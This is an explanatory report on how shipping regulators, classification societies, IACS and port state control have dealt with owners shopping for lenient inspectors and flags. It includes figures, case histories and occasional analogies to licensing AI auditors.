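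Insurers set up the system to get honest grades, but today the shipowner picks the society and pays it. The fee covers two kinds of certificate. One is a private class certificate, which insurers, lenders and charterers (companies that hire ships) often require. The others are statutory certificates, which the society issues for the flag state and the ship needs to trade legally.

One survey can serve for both class and statutory certification. If a classification society withdraws a ship's class, the flag state generally cancels the ship's statutory certificates for construction and equipment too. A surveyor can therefore stop a ship from trading, but the owner can switch to another society.

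IACS warns that a class certificate is not a warranty of safety or seaworthiness. A surveyor might board the ship only once a year, and then examines a sample of the structure. Between visits, the classification society depends on the owner to report any damage.

### Class hopping

Suppose a classification society's surveyor finds badly corroded steel in a ballast tank and orders a repair that will cost $2 million and keep the ship in dock for three weeks. A second society, keen for business, offers to accept the ship now and inspect the tank next year. The owner switches societies to postpone the repair, and the first society loses a client because it was strict.

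Owners may also move to save on fees. *A tale of two ships* (Barnard, 2000) reports that in 2000 the commercial manager of the Polish Register of Shipping said it charged $20,000 where Lloyd's Register or the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) could charge $100,000. But that $80,000 saving is only 4% of the cost of the hypothetical repair, so an owner with a rusty ship would be attracted mainly by a surveyor who overlooked the rust. An owner with a sound ship might well move for the lower fee, and that would make nobody less safe.

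The European Commission's *On the Safety of the Seaborne Oil Trade* (2000) said that classification societies had become more commercial and competed strongly for clients, that new societies of varying quality were appearing, and that owners switched between them more and more often. It also cited reports that a single society might apply different standards depending on the flag or the client. This kind of leniency would be the hardest to detect, because a society could be strict with most owners and lenient with the few who were likely to leave.

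The Commission wanted a new law, and it gave no figures for how often owners switched inspectors or why. But it explained why owners had little reason to spend money on repairs. Charterers hired about 10% of tankers on short-term contracts in 1974 and half by 1999. Old tankers earned about as much as new ones, so an owner who replaced worn steel could not expect a better price.

One case fits the complaint closely. Barnard reports that in 1997 IACS suspended the Polish Register after complaints about how it handled ships that a Greek operator, Cavo d'Oro Shipping, had moved to it from other societies. The operator's fleet included the *Leader L*, a bulk carrier built in 1977, which sank in March 2000, killing 18 of its crew.

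### What membership requires

Seven classification societies founded IACS in 1968. It now has 12 members, and more than 50 other societies are not members, according to IACS's *Annual Review 2024*. IACS introduced its requirements in stages.

IACS's original purpose was to set common technical rules. Its members agree on minimum requirements and write them into their own rules, which may be stricter. For decades societies could still compete over design, because a shipyard could look for the one that would approve the thinnest steel. A German society's magazine, nonstop (2005), announced that the members had agreed in June 2005 on Common Structural Rules for new tankers and bulk carriers, which applied from April 2006.

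In the early 1990s IACS added a quality scheme that societies must comply with to be members. It covers matters such as how a society trains its surveyors and checks their work. IACS's own auditors originally checked compliance, but in 2009 IACS promised the European Commission that outside certification bodies would take over by January 2011.

However, each society chooses its own certification body, so some shopping for lenient auditors is still possible among the societies themselves. The Polish Register (Polski Rejestr Statków) used a certification body from Poland's Military University of Technology, according to its *Quality policy*, although IACS had authorised that body for the work.

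IACS's rule against class hopping is the transfer-of-class procedure. IACS members already had an agreement on transfers in 2000, according to a European Parliament summary. In February of that year, two months after the tanker *Erika* sank, IACS announced that when a ship changed societies, the old society would also pass on computerised survey records, including measurements of the remaining steel thickness.

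### One transfer, step by step

Suppose the owner of a 17-year-old bulk carrier wants to move it from one IACS member society, North, to another, South. North has told the owner to replace corroded steel in a ballast tank by 1 March and to repair a hatch cover by 1 September. It is now 10 April and the owner has done neither, so the tank repair is overdue and the hatch repair is outstanding but not yet late.

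IACS's *Procedure for Transfer of Class* (2021) sets out what must happen:

1. The owner asks South in writing to take the ship, and authorises it to get the ship's record from North.
2. South notifies North within two working days. North then has two working days to send a list of overdue surveys and of its conditions, with their due dates. It must also warn South about recent surveys whose reports haven't arrived yet.
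3. North's own surveyors must see the tank repair completed, because the ship is at least 15 years old. If it were younger, South could check the repair, but would still have to follow North's specification.
4. South surveys the ship itself, even if North's records are in order. A bulk carrier of this age needs the fuller survey normally due halfway through each five-year cycle or at its end, whichever comes next. A ship under five years old would need only an annual survey.
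5. South gives the flag state three working days to add instructions. It may then issue an interim certificate, which lets the ship trade. The certificate or the ship's survey record must list the hatch repair and its September deadline.
6. North hands over its survey records within a month of South's request, and South reviews them before finally accepting the ship. If late information reveals another overdue repair, the owner must deal with it at the next port. Otherwise South must withdraw the certificate, unless the ship sails straight to a suitable port for the work.
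7. South reports back to North on what it did about each condition. If North believes that South broke the rules, it can raise the matter with South and then use IACS's complaints procedure.

Later versions have changed details but kept these steps. The version in force since January 2026 requires owners of passenger ships to supply extra plans, because European officials had found that fire-control plans sometimes went missing after a transfer, according to IACS's *Technical Background (TB) documents for PRs issued after 1 July 2009* (2025).

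Step 3 is clever because North has no commercial reason to be lenient about the tank when it is about to lose the client anyway. It may even have a reason to be difficult, which is perhaps why the procedure sets such short deadlines for it. If North doesn't reply within three working days, South may rely on the copy of the record that the owner provides.

The procedure has two large gaps. First, it passes on only what North wrote down. An owner who expects a harsh survey in June can leave in May, before North has set any conditions, and South's entry survey is then the main protection. Second, it binds only societies that undergo checks under the IACS quality scheme, so it would not stop a society outside the scheme from accepting the ship with the tank unrepaired.

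A flag state can make class hopping harder for its own customers than IACS does. In September 2025 Liberia, the world's largest open registry, ordered that the old society complete all overdue surveys and close *all* its conditions before a ship of any age may change societies, according to the Liberia Maritime Authority's *Change of Class* (2025). The owner in the example would also have to repair the hatch cover or get Liberia's permission to postpone the repair.

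Classification societies still compete for ships that transfer from other societies. The Croatian Register of Shipping's brochure *Change to CRS Class* promises owners a "simple and inexpensive process". The survey may still be strict, but we can't tell from the brochure.

### Which members IACS removed

IACS expelled the Polish Register in June 2000, citing "serious managerial shortcomings". An IACS audit suggested that the *Leader L* had been in poor condition for some time while the register classed it.

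Expulsion hurt the register's clients at once. Barnard describes a Greek owner whose contract with a German trading house required class from an IACS member. His ship was in Argentina and had been in dry dock only nine months earlier. He expected changing societies to cost him $150,000, almost twice the $80,000 fee gap that the Polish manager boasted of. Owners of about 200 other Greek ships faced similar trouble. TradeWinds reported at the time that charterers, insurers and bankers often required IACS class.

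This is good evidence that private customers can make a weak approval expensive, as critics of the race-to-the-bottom argument would expect. But these customers relied on IACS membership. They accepted the Polish Register's certificates until June, although IACS had suspended the Register three years earlier.

The expulsion also raised doubts about whether IACS treated its members equally. At the same meeting, members rejected a proposal to suspend RINA, the Italian society that had classed the *Erika*. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Classification society expelled* noted that the Polish Register was expelled before the report on the case was complete, and that other societies had stayed members after large and costly losses. The register's commercial manager alleged that rivals wanted to kill it because it had taken their business.

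He had an obvious motive to say so, and the 1997 suspension suggests that the register's problems were real. But its competitors judged it, and they could expect to gain its better ships. The vote on RINA is harder to defend. IACS may have found it easier to expel the register, a cut-price rival, than RINA, which had hosted the conference from which IACS grew.

IACS removed the Russian register in March 2022 because of sanctions, not the quality of its inspections. IACS is based in Britain, and it concluded after legal advice that sanctions made the register's membership untenable. At least 75% of members had to agree, according to Maritime London's *IACS Council withdraws Russian Register's membership of IACS* (2022). In *International Association of Classification Societies has taken an illegitimate decision to withdraw* (2022), the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping called the decision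 illegitimate and contrary to the IACS charter. ENGINE's *International classification council revokes Russian membership* (2022) reported that the register said it was preparing an appeal. Lloyd's List expected the loss of membership to isolate Russian shipowners further.

### The *Erika* and the *Prestige*

Both of the tanker disasters that did most to change European law involved ships in the class of an IACS member.

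The *Erika* was 25 years old and flew Malta's flag. In 1998 it moved to RINA from Bureau Veritas, another IACS member. According to the European Commission, it then completed a five-yearly survey that year, port inspectors found no deficiencies in May 1999, and the charterer's inspection found it suitable. In December 1999 it broke in two off Brittany, and its oil polluted about 400 kilometres of coast.

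In 2008 a criminal court in Paris convicted RINA of causing pollution through negligence, along with the ship's owner and manager and the oil company Total. RINA argued that it shared Malta's immunity in foreign courts because it had issued certificates on Malta's behalf. An appeal court ruled in 2010 that RINA had given up any such immunity by taking part in the case. In 2012 France's highest court upheld the conviction. It also found that RINA had acted recklessly and so could not rely on the treaty that directs most claims over oil spills to the shipowner.

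The *Prestige*, a 26-year-old Bahamas-flagged tanker classed by ABS, sank off north-west Spain in November 2002. Spain sued ABS in New York, arguing that the society had recklessly certified an unfit ship. A US appeals court ruled against Spain in 2012, holding that even if ABS owed Spain a duty not to be reckless, Spain had not produced enough evidence that ABS had been reckless.

The two cases differed in their facts as well as their law, so they don't prove that American courts would have acquitted RINA. But American judges have been wary of making societies pay damages. In an earlier case, a cruise company sought $264 million from ABS, which had charged $85,000. The appeals court ruled in 1993 that, given this difference, the parties can't have meant ABS to insure the ship.

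A society's double role also makes its liability uncertain. It acts as a private business when it issues a class certificate, but on behalf of a government when it issues a statutory one. Foreign courts usually can't judge a government's acts, so a society sued over statutory work can claim immunity. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this defence in 2020, in a case brought against RINA in Italy by relatives of some of the more than 1,000 people who died when the ferry *Al Salam Boccaccio 98* sank in 2006. The court ruled that certifying a ship for Panama did not give RINA immunity unless it had exercised public powers. An AI auditor with a state licence might try the same defence, although a licence to do private audits is a weaker basis for it than authority to issue a government's certificates.

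### EU recognition and the IMO code

The EU began regulating classification societies in 1994, with a directive on which of them could work for its member states. Each government decided for itself whether a society met the directive's criteria. Once one government had recognised a society based in the EU, the others were not supposed to refuse it, though they could limit how many societies they used. A society could therefore have gained from seeking recognition in a lenient country. The imagined Illinois amendment would allow the same kind of licensor shopping.

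After the *Erika* disaster, the European Commission found that nobody had checked centrally whether recognised societies met the criteria, either when they were first recognised or later. It did not accuse any country of attracting societies with easy terms, but it had begun 12 legal actions against governments for missing the deadline to write the directive into national law. It proposed to grant and withdraw recognition itself, and the EU adopted this in 2001.

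Regulation 391/2009 now contains the main rules. The Commission assesses each recognised society at least every two years, with the help of inspectors from the European Maritime Safety Agency. The Commission can fine a society up to 5% of its average annual turnover from the work the regulation covers, or withdraw recognition. The European Commission (2016) explains that the society must apply its rules strictly to every ship in its class, whatever the flag. A society that applied a looser standard to Panamanian ships than to French ones would therefore risk its European business.

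The regulation also makes much of the transfer procedure legally binding. A recognised society that breaks the transfer rules now risks a penalty from the Commission as well as a complaint from a rival.

The EU did less about liability. Under a companion directive, if a court makes a flag state pay for an accident, the state can recover money from the society that inspected the ship. For deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence, the society must repay everything the court attributes to it. For ordinary negligence, the state may cap the repayment, but at no less than €4 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage. The property minimum would cover about 1% of the cleanup after the *Erika*, which the Commission estimated in 2000 would cost about €200 million.

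The worldwide equivalent is the IMO's Recognised Organisations Code, which became compulsory in 2015. It replaced older guidelines with one set of requirements for the societies' independence, staff and quality systems. It also requires flag states to make a formal agreement with each society they authorise and to supervise its work. Surveyors and the staff who approve designs must meet the code's minimum qualifications, according to IACS's *The Respective Roles of Classification Societies and Vetting Agencies*.

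The code depends on flag states to enforce it, and the IMO can't withdraw a society's authorisation. A flag state that wants to attract old ships can authorise a lenient society and supervise it badly. An owner who wants a lenient inspector must therefore also find a flag state that accepts its certificates. The EU prevented this for its members' flags by acting as the only licensor, but other flag states remained free to choose which societies to authorise.

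### When the club kept others out

If charterers and insurers insist on IACS class, a society outside IACS will struggle to win good clients, however careful it is. In May 2009 the European Commission said it was concerned that IACS had broken competition law. It suspected IACS of preventing other societies from joining, and of denying them access to its working groups and technical background documents. This would have made it harder for rivals to enter the market, according to the Commission's announcement on European Sources Online.

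IACS disagreed with the assessment but offered five-year binding commitments (European Commission, 2009). The Commission accepted them in October 2009 and closed the case without deciding whether IACS had broken the law.

IACS's commitments in *Case COMP/39416 Ship Classification* included ten published criteria for membership, such as independence from shipowners and shipbuilders. IACS had to give written reasons for refusing, suspending or removing a member, and to create an independent board to hear appeals. Non-member societies could take part in its technical discussions, copy its rules free of charge, and ask outside auditors to check their compliance with the IACS quality scheme.

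The Polish Register returned to IACS in June 2011. MarinePoland's *Polish Register of Shipping in IACS* (2011) says the new criteria had made membership "realistic". The register may also have improved in the 11 years since its expulsion, so its return doesn't prove that the old rules had kept out a competent society.

One of the criteria still favours established firms. An applicant needs extensive experience of assessing the design and construction of ships, which is hard for a new society to get because an owner ordering a ship has good reason to choose a society that insurers and lenders already accept. Some experience requirement is hard to avoid, since a novice shouldn't be approving a supertanker. An association of AI auditors could face the same problem if it required experience with frontier models, because only a few developers could provide it.

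### Do members' ships perform better?

Ships classed by IACS members generally do better in port inspections. For 2022–2024, Tokyo MOU's *Performance of Recognized Organization* (2025) rates two societies outside IACS as low performers, but it rates the Polish Register, which has rejoined IACS, as only medium.

A better record among IACS members could mean that IACS makes them inspect more carefully, or that they get better ships in the first place. The second explanation must account for some of the difference, because owners with valuable ships and cautious customers need classification by an IACS member, and members can turn away ships that look risky. ABS, for example, examines ships over 15 years old before starting a transfer, and its chief surveyor must approve many of the large ships over 20.

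IACS says its Common Structural Rules contributed to a "dramatic improvement" in casualty statistics. It also credits tougher surveys and the IMO's standards for protective coatings, which arrived at around the same time, so the statistics can't isolate the effect of the structural rules. Those rules also govern how yards build new ships, so even a clear effect wouldn't show whether surveyors are willing to fail old ones.

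The Polish Register kept its surveyors when IACS expelled it. If the average condition of its fleet had then declined, that would not by itself show that membership had kept the ships in good condition, because the best ships were also the most likely to leave. One of TradeWinds's sources predicted a "feeding frenzy" among rival societies for the more attractive part of the fleet. The average ship left behind would have been worse even if every surveyor had worked exactly as before.

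IACS members can do some good by refusing bad ships, because the owner must then either repair the ship or settle for a society that many charterers and insurers won't accept, which makes neglect more expensive. But if the owner doesn't repair the ship, it may keep trading with a weaker society's certificate, and the refusal then does not make the coasts it passes any safer.

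## What inspection in port did about lenient flags and inspectors

A ship with a lenient flag and a lenient classification society still has to enter other countries' ports, where officials can inspect it. European countries began coordinating these inspections in 1982, and most of the maritime world has since copied them. Port inspection made neglecting a ship more expensive for owners who trade with strict countries, but it has done much less about ships whose owners can avoid those countries.

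### Why ports could act

A flag state loses registration fees when it turns away an unsafe ship. A port state has no such fees to lose, and its own coast is at risk if the ship breaks up. It can inspect the ship without the flag state's permission because a ship in port is in its territory. The main safety treaties also require port states not to give more favourable treatment to ships whose flag states have not joined. An owner therefore gains little in these ports by choosing a flag state that has ratified fewer conventions.

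But ports compete too. If Rotterdam detained ships that Antwerp let sail, owners could send their cargo to Antwerp, so port states had good reason to act together. Eight North Sea states signed a first memorandum in The Hague in 1978, according to *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections* (Mejia, Cariou and Wolff, 2010). That same year the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, ran aground off Brittany. The outcry led to a broader agreement, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU), which fourteen countries signed in January 1982. It now has 28 members, including Canada, though it suspended Russia in May 2022.

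Eight other regional agreements, including the Tokyo MoU for Asia and the Pacific, cover most of the world's remaining coasts. The United States runs its own scheme through the Coast Guard. The International Chamber of Shipping's *Flag State Table 2018* (2018) treats Paris, Tokyo and the Coast Guard as the three principal authorities.

Some flag states are also port states. Malta and Cyprus have large open registries and belong to the Paris MoU, so they help run the scheme that rates their own flags.

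### From selection to detention

Paris MoU members carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025, according to the organisation's annual report, *Port State Control* (2026). Inspectors can't board every ship, so they use a shared database to choose which ones to inspect. Since 2011 it has rated each ship's risk on seven factors: the ship's type and age, its flag, its classification society, the record of the company that operates it, and the deficiencies and detentions that inspectors recorded in the previous 36 months. A high-risk ship is due for inspection about every six months, and a low-risk one every two or three years.

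The choice of flag and classification society therefore affects how often inspectors come aboard. A ship can count as low-risk only if its flag is on the Paris MoU's white list and has gone through an IMO audit, so the owner of a sound ship has a reason to pay for a respectable flag.

If the owner of the 17-year-old bulk carrier with the corroded ballast tank avoids the repair by moving to a classification society outside IACS, the ship still faces inspection when it calls at Rotterdam. An inspector reads its certificates and walks through the bridge, deck and engine room. The inspector does not have to accept the new society's certificate as proof that the steel is sound. If something looks wrong, the inspector can examine the ship more closely, which may include opening the tank.

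The inspector records each fault as a deficiency and sets a deadline for fixing it. If a fault makes the ship unsafe to sail, the inspector can detain the ship. It must then stay in port until the owner fixes the fault, unless the inspector lets it sail directly to a named repair yard.

A detained ship loses 5.6 days on average, according to RightShip's *The Inspection Iceberg*, which covers inspections worldwide in 2025. If the bulk carrier earns $20,000 a day (an invented figure), the delay costs $112,000, far less than the $2 million repair the owner was avoiding. Detention hurts the owner mainly by forcing the repair anyway, at a time and place someone else has chosen. The Paris MoU also publishes the result under the ship's name, where charterers and insurers can read it.

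The harshest penalty is refusal of access, which bans a ship from every port in the region. Members imposed 19 bans in 2025, the most since 2019. Of the 45 bans from 2023 to 2025, 33 were for repeated detentions, 11 for failing to go to the repair yard, and one for sailing away while under detention.

Under EU rules, a first ban generally lasts at least three months and a second at least a year. Three months at $20,000 a day is $1.8 million, almost the price of the tank repair. But an owner can trade the ship elsewhere during the ban, and loses no money if the ship never visits Europe anyway.

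### How a flag gets onto the black list

The Paris MoU also rates flag states, using three years of inspections. It sets two limits on how many detentions a flag's ships may have:

- Upper limit = N×p + 0.5 + z×√(N×p×(1−p))
- Lower limit = N×p − 0.5 − z×√(N×p×(1−p))

N is the number of inspections, and p is the share of inspections that may end in detention, which the Paris MoU sets at 7%. The square root measures how far the number of detentions typically varies by chance. The multiplier z is 1.645, which gives 95% certainty that a flag above the upper limit is really worse than 7%. The 0.5 adjusts for detentions coming in whole numbers.

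If inspectors have boarded a flag's ships 200 times, a 7% detention rate would mean 14 detentions. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.07 × 0.93), or about 3.61, and multiplying it by 1.645 gives 5.94. Adding 0.5 and 5.94 to 14 gives an upper limit of 20.44, and subtracting them gives a lower limit of 7.56. A flag with 21 or more detentions therefore goes on the black list, one with 7 or fewer on the white list, and one in between on the grey list. The calculation needs at least 30 inspections in three years, a volume that licensors of AI auditors may never reach.

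The Paris MoU's current lists, which took effect in July 2026, contain 40 white flags, 19 grey and 10 black. The table shows six of these flags and gives the limits as whole numbers of detentions.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Rate | White list at or below | Black list at or above | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | 330 | 393 | White |
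| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | 408 | 477 | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | 368 | 434 | White |
| South Korea | 219 | 9 | 4.1% | 8 | 23 | Grey |
| Palau | 517 | 60 | 11.6% | 26 | 47 | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | 4 | 16 | Black |

Panama is on the white list and South Korea is on the grey list, although inspectors detained Panamanian ships at a higher rate. This is because the formula accounts for the number of inspections. South Korea had only 219, so its low detention rate could be partly luck, while Panama's 5,731 are enough to be confident that its rate is below 7%.

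But 7% is a lenient threshold, because only about 4% of inspections across the region ended in detention from 2023 to 2025. If the Paris MoU set p at 4%, Panama's upper limit would fall to about 254 detentions, and its 338 would put it on the black list. Liberia would drop to the grey list, and the Marshall Islands would stay on the white list. Being on the white list therefore shows that a flag meets a lenient standard, but doesn't show that the flag's officials are careful.

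The Paris MoU ranks flags within each list by repeating the calculation with the limit changed in steps of three percentage points. Cameroon would fail even if the limit were 25%.

The ratings have other weaknesses. Inspectors choose ships they expect to have problems and go back to them more often, so the inspections aren't a random sample of a flag's fleet. Detention rates also vary by type of ship. In 2025, inspectors detained general cargo ships in 6.8% of inspections and container ships in 2.0%. A flag with many general cargo ships may therefore look careless because of the types of ship it registers, just as a flag with old ships may look careless in the accident statistics.

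Still, flag states care about their ratings. Panama returned from the grey list to the white list in 2026 after an effort to purge its registry, according to The Maritime Executive's *Panama Ship Registry Returns to Paris MoU “White List”*, and its government publicised the figures. The black list has also shrunk, from 14 flags in the 2018 report (Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published*) to 10 now. This may be partly because flags improved and partly because bad ships went elsewhere. The Paris MoU plans to change its rating methods in July 2027.

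### A separate score for the inspectors

The flag list rates the states that license inspectors. A separate table rates the inspectors themselves, the classification societies that act as recognised organisations. The flag list alone would do little to expose an owner who chose Liberia's respectable flag and then the most lenient society that Liberia accepts.

A detention counts against a society only if the fault was in something the society had certified and its surveyor should have caught it. Deep corrosion usually counts, because it takes years to develop. Faulty equipment generally counts if it must already have been faulty at the last survey, or if the society surveyed the ship within the previous 90 days. A fire door that the crew wedged open last week doesn't count.

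This test excludes most detentions. In 2018, inspectors attributed 97 of 566 detentions (17%) to a society. In 2025, the entries for individual societies add up to 101, compared with 688 total detentions, or about one in seven.

The Paris MoU rates classification societies with the same formula, but p is 2% and a society needs at least 60 inspections in three years to be rated. For 2023–2025 it rates 11 societies as high performers, 18 as medium and 3 as low. All 12 members of IACS are rated high or medium. The Bulgarian Register of Shipping is rated low because it had 11 detentions in 273 inspections, above its upper limit of 9.8.

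The standard is again generous. Societies were responsible for a detention in 0.43% of inspections in 2025, about a fifth of the permitted 2%. As a result, societies with very different records can get the same top rating. ABS and RINA are both rated high performers, but ABS had 5 detentions in 6,270 inspections, while RINA had 25 in 6,878, a rate more than four times as high. A charterer who reads only the rating would miss this difference, though the numbers are public.

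The worst entry is "Other", which pools the societies without a line of their own. Port inspectors boarded their ships 342 times in three years and held the society responsible for 35 detentions, or 10% of inspections. For ABS the figure is 0.08%. An owner looking for a lenient society would presumably look first among these little-known ones. Pooling also protects them, because the table doesn't show which of them were responsible.

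### Did inspections make ships safer?

The most encouraging result comes from Sweden, where an inspection reduced the deficiencies found at the next one by an estimated 63%. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, analysed 4,080 observations from the Swedish Maritime Administration for 1996 to 2001 and based the estimate on 874 cases in which inspectors had boarded the same ship again.

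Part of that fall may have happened anyway. A ship with eight faults may have been inspected at a bad moment, and it will probably do better next time even if nobody learned anything. Likewise, ships that do well at one inspection may do worse at the next. In the Indian Ocean data that Mejia and colleagues studied, half of the bulk carriers that had no faults at one inspection had at least one at the next. The Swedish study also has no later results for ships that never came back, and some of those may have been avoiding Sweden.

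The Indian Ocean study is less encouraging about what owners repair. It covers 42,071 inspections by 18 countries from 2002 to 2009. Ships with deficiencies usually had fewer at the next inspection, in more than 70% of cases for gas carriers but only about 55% for general cargo ships. Yet the same kinds of fault tended to recur. Allowing for age, type and other characteristics, a ship with a fault in its fire or safety equipment at one inspection was about 17 percentage points more likely to have one at the next. For structural faults the difference was about 16 points.

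Faults in paperwork and management were less persistent, probably because they are cheap to correct. Steel repairs are expensive, especially for an old ship with only a few years of income left to cover them. Some owners seem to have fixed only what inspectors required and left the ship's general condition much as it was.

Fewer deficiencies matter mainly if fewer ships sink, so Franses and Knapp's *Econometric analysis on the effectiveness across port state control regimes* (2007) combined 183,819 inspections from several regions with casualty records from three sources over six years. It measured an effect of inspections on the probability of very serious casualties (lost ships, deaths and severe pollution) but could not measure one for serious or less serious casualties.

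That pattern is plausible, because an inspector who makes an owner replace corroded steel may prevent a sinking but can do little about a captain who misjudges the distance to a harbour wall. Measuring what inspections prevent is also hard, because inspectors go to dangerous ships first. A simple comparison could therefore make inspected ships look more likely to have accidents, even if every inspection helped.

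Inspectors also miss many of the ships that go on to have accidents. Researchers told TradeWinds that more than 70% of the ships in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not been inspected that year. The figure is less damning than it sounds, because most ships go a year without an inspection. Inspectors worldwide boarded about 32,470 ships in 2025, out of more than 100,000 merchant ships, many of which never leave their home waters. The pandemic also kept inspectors at home for part of 2020 and 2021.

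But inspectors who were good at picking dangerous ships should have caught far more than 30% of them. The researchers estimated that better predictions could nearly halve the number of risky ships that inspectors miss. Their model relied less on past detentions and more on the kinds of ship that have serious accidents.

Detentions worldwide rose by about 70% in five years while inspections stayed flat, according to *Preventable PSC Detentions are Increasing Across the Fleet*, a paper in The Maritime Executive by Survitec, which sells marine safety equipment. The trend depends heavily on the starting year. In the Paris region, detentions rose 78%, from 387 in the pandemic year of 2020 to 688 in 2025, but there had been 698 in 2017. The detention rate was 3.9% in 2017, fell to about 3% by 2019, and reached 4.2% in 2025. It is unclear from these figures whether the ships or the inspectors changed.

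The Tokyo MoU concludes from its own figures that its inspection scheme works, but the figures don't establish this. It carried out 35,546 inspections in 2025, and World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* cites as proof a falling casualty rate that is closely correlated with the detention rate. Ships became safer almost everywhere in those decades, for several reasons, so both rates could have fallen without one causing the other.

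### Did owners leave bad flags, or strict ones?

The selection rules should push owners towards respectable flags. An owner with a sound ship under Palau's flag faces extra inspections because other ships under that flag are in poor condition, and can avoid them by moving to the Marshall Islands. Switching is harder for an owner with a bad ship, because the registries with the best ratings may not accept it.

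Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control inspections influence flag- and class-hopping phenomena in shipping?*, followed about 7,500 ships over six years of inspections. They found that ships in relatively poor condition were more likely to change flag and classification society, as were ships that had changed before. A ship can't lose its record this way, because its IMO number stays with the hull for life. But a new flag and society change two of the other factors that inspectors use to select ships.

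*Flag choice and Port State Control inspections* (Fan, Luo and Yin, 2014) found that port inspections made owners more likely to register abroad. Inspections may lead owners to choose foreign flags, but inspectors may also board a ship because of its foreign flag, so the study estimated both effects together, using ship registrations and inspection records from the Paris, Tokyo and Indian Ocean regions. It found that simpler methods gave misleading answers.

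This doesn't by itself mean that owners wanted a lenient flag, because they may have moved to a foreign flag with a better inspection record than their own country's. In *Flag Choice Behaviour in the World Merchant Fleet*, Luo, Fan and Li analysed the flags of 48,477 ships and distinguished between operators from traditional maritime countries and those based in countries with open registries.

Luo and colleagues conclude that operators from traditional countries who left their national flag mainly wanted lower costs and more freedom over crews, and that they moved good ships. Most of the ships they moved to foreign flags had certificates from IACS members, and operators were more likely to leave if the national fleet lost many ships. They were also more likely to leave if port inspectors often boarded ships under the national flag, and if their own government enforced the rules strictly,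 which looks like seeking leniency.

Operators from open-registry countries differed in that they tended to move ships *without* IACS class to another country's flag. Cost is a weaker reason for them to leave, because their home flag is already cheap. Luo and colleagues suggest that these ships could no longer meet the home registry's standards. If they are right, the owners most interested in leniency were those who already had cheap crews and low taxes.

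The same study estimated which registries compete with each other. If Panama raised its registration fee by 10%, the probability that an operator from a traditional country would choose Panama would fall by about 5.5%. The probability of choosing Liberia would rise by 3.2%, but that of choosing Hong Kong, which is stricter, would rise by only 1.4%. So a lax registry competes mainly with other lax registries. But the study's grouping of registries is doubtful, because it puts Cambodia with Hong Kong and Singapore among the stricter ones, although Cambodia was then on the Paris black list. The data also cover only one point in time, so they can't show whether owners respond to a new rating by changing flags.

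A blacklisted flag may lose its best ships first, as the Polish Register probably did after its expulsion from IACS, and this would make its record even worse. A registry that wants to keep good owners will try to avoid this, as Panama did, but one that has already lost them has little reason to try and may do better by taking ships that other registries don't want. The Tanzania and Comoros registries still operate despite detention rates above 20%.

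An owner can also choose a flag with too few inspections to rate. Ships flying Nauru's flag were inspected four times in 2025 and detained twice, a very high rate, but Nauru appears on none of the three lists.

### Uneven ports

How well port inspection works depends on the ports a ship visits. In the Black Sea region, inspectors detained 9.07% of the ships they inspected in 2025, the highest rate since the region adopted its current system, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. The Paris region's rate is under 5%. The Black Sea probably has worse ships, since many are small, old cargo vessels. But stricter inspection would also raise the detention rate, and a very low rate could mean either excellent ships or lenient inspectors.

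Inspectors in different countries also look for different things. After allowing for the ships' age, type, flag and classification society, Mejia and colleagues found that a deficiency recorded in Australia was 9 percentage points more likely to concern fire or safety equipment than one recorded in the smaller Indian Ocean countries, and 7 points less likely to concern the ship's structure. An owner whose ship had good fire equipment but a weak structure might therefore prefer inspection in Australia.

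Australia carried out 56% of the inspections in that region, though 18 countries took part. A ship that traded only between the region's other ports would have met far fewer inspectors. Owners of neglected ships can choose such routes, though they may have to accept lower freight rates.

### The tankers that stay away

The clearest failure of port inspection involves tankers carrying sanctioned oil. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments restricted the shipping and insuring of Russian oil, as they had already done with Iranian oil. Reputable flag registries, insurers and classification societies risked penalties if they served ships that broke the rules. Traders responded by buying old tankers and running them without these services, creating what the industry calls the shadow fleet.

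In 2025, S&P Global counted 940 tankers that had broken Western sanctions or were at high risk of doing so. Their average age was 20 years. Shipbreakers in South Asia are unwilling to take sanctioned tankers, so ships that might otherwise have been scrapped in Bangladesh keep carrying crude oil.

These ships load in countries that want to sell the oil and unload in countries that want to buy it, so neither country has much reason to detain them. They pass Denmark or Spain on the way but don't stop, and the Paris MoU says that such ships fall outside its normal system. Port inspectors can board a ship only once it has called at their port, so a coastal state can face the risk of an oil spill from a ship it never had the chance to inspect.

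At first many of these tankers shopped for lenient flags in the usual way. USM's *Over 50% of sanctioned vessels sail under false flags* reports that Benin's fleet grew by almost 50,000% in 2025, from next to nothing, and Gambia's by 574%. Paris MoU members inspected only eight Gambian ships that year, too few to rate the flag. RUSI's *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform* reports that flag-hopping peaked in 2025 and attributes it to poor coordination between countries over who is responsible for registries.

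Western governments then pressured the registries. The EU and Britain, for example, imposed sanctions on Intershipping Services, a company in the United Arab Emirates that had run Gabon's registry. Comoros, which had grown into one of the 30 largest flags, cut its register after inspections.

When real flags closed, many owners used false ones. A ship flies a false flag when it claims a registration that the country never granted, sometimes with papers from a fraudulent registry that pretends to act for that country. The IMO's database listed 470 such ships at the end of 2025 and 580 by mid-2026, according to Windward, a maritime data company whose figures appear in 20Cube's *False flag vessel operations reach record levels in 2026* (2026). Windward counted 22 fraudulent registries. About 90% of the tankers that use them are under Western sanctions, according to Windward figures in The Maritime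 Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions*.

An owner who does this is no longer shopping for a lenient licensor, since the ship has no licensor. Many such ships have no proper inspector either. Of 529 falsely flagged ships that the IMO's staff listed in early 2026, 356 had no cover from any recognised classification society, according to AIS Vessel Tracker's *IMO identifies 529 vessels flying false flags as registry fraud surges*.

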